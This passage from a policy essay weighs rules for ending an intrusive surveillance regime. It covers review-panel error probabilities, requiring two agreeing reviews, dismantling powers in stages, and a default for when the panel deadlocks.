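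Even honest reviewers make mistakes, and the procedure determines which mistakes are more common. Suppose that a panel reviews the regime every ten years and that, while the danger continues, each review has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly declaring it over. Over a century, the chance of at least one such error is about 40 per cent. If the rule requires two successive reviews to agree, and their errors are independent, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. But the rule also delays exit once the danger has ended. If each review has an 80 per cent chance of recognizing that it has, the average wait rises from about 12 to 28 years. At a lock-in hazard of 0.05 per cent a year, the delay adds about 0.8 percentage points of risk, which seems acceptable. The errors would probably not be fully independent, since both panels would see much of the same evidence, so the second review should use different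 experts and new tests.

Officials could also end the regime in stages, so that a mistake would do less damage. They might first stop recording inside homes and delete the archives, then remove the cameras from public places, and end DNA screening last because it intrudes little. Ending the regime in one region first, as a test, would not limit the damage from a pathogen that could spread worldwide after a single release.

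The rule would also need a default for when the panel could not reach a decision. If the default were to continue the regime, its supporters could prolong it by withholding evidence. If the default were to end it, a deadlock could expose everybody to an attack. One compromise is for the most intrusive powers to end automatically while the narrow ones continue, so that both supporters and opponents would have something to lose by blocking a decision.
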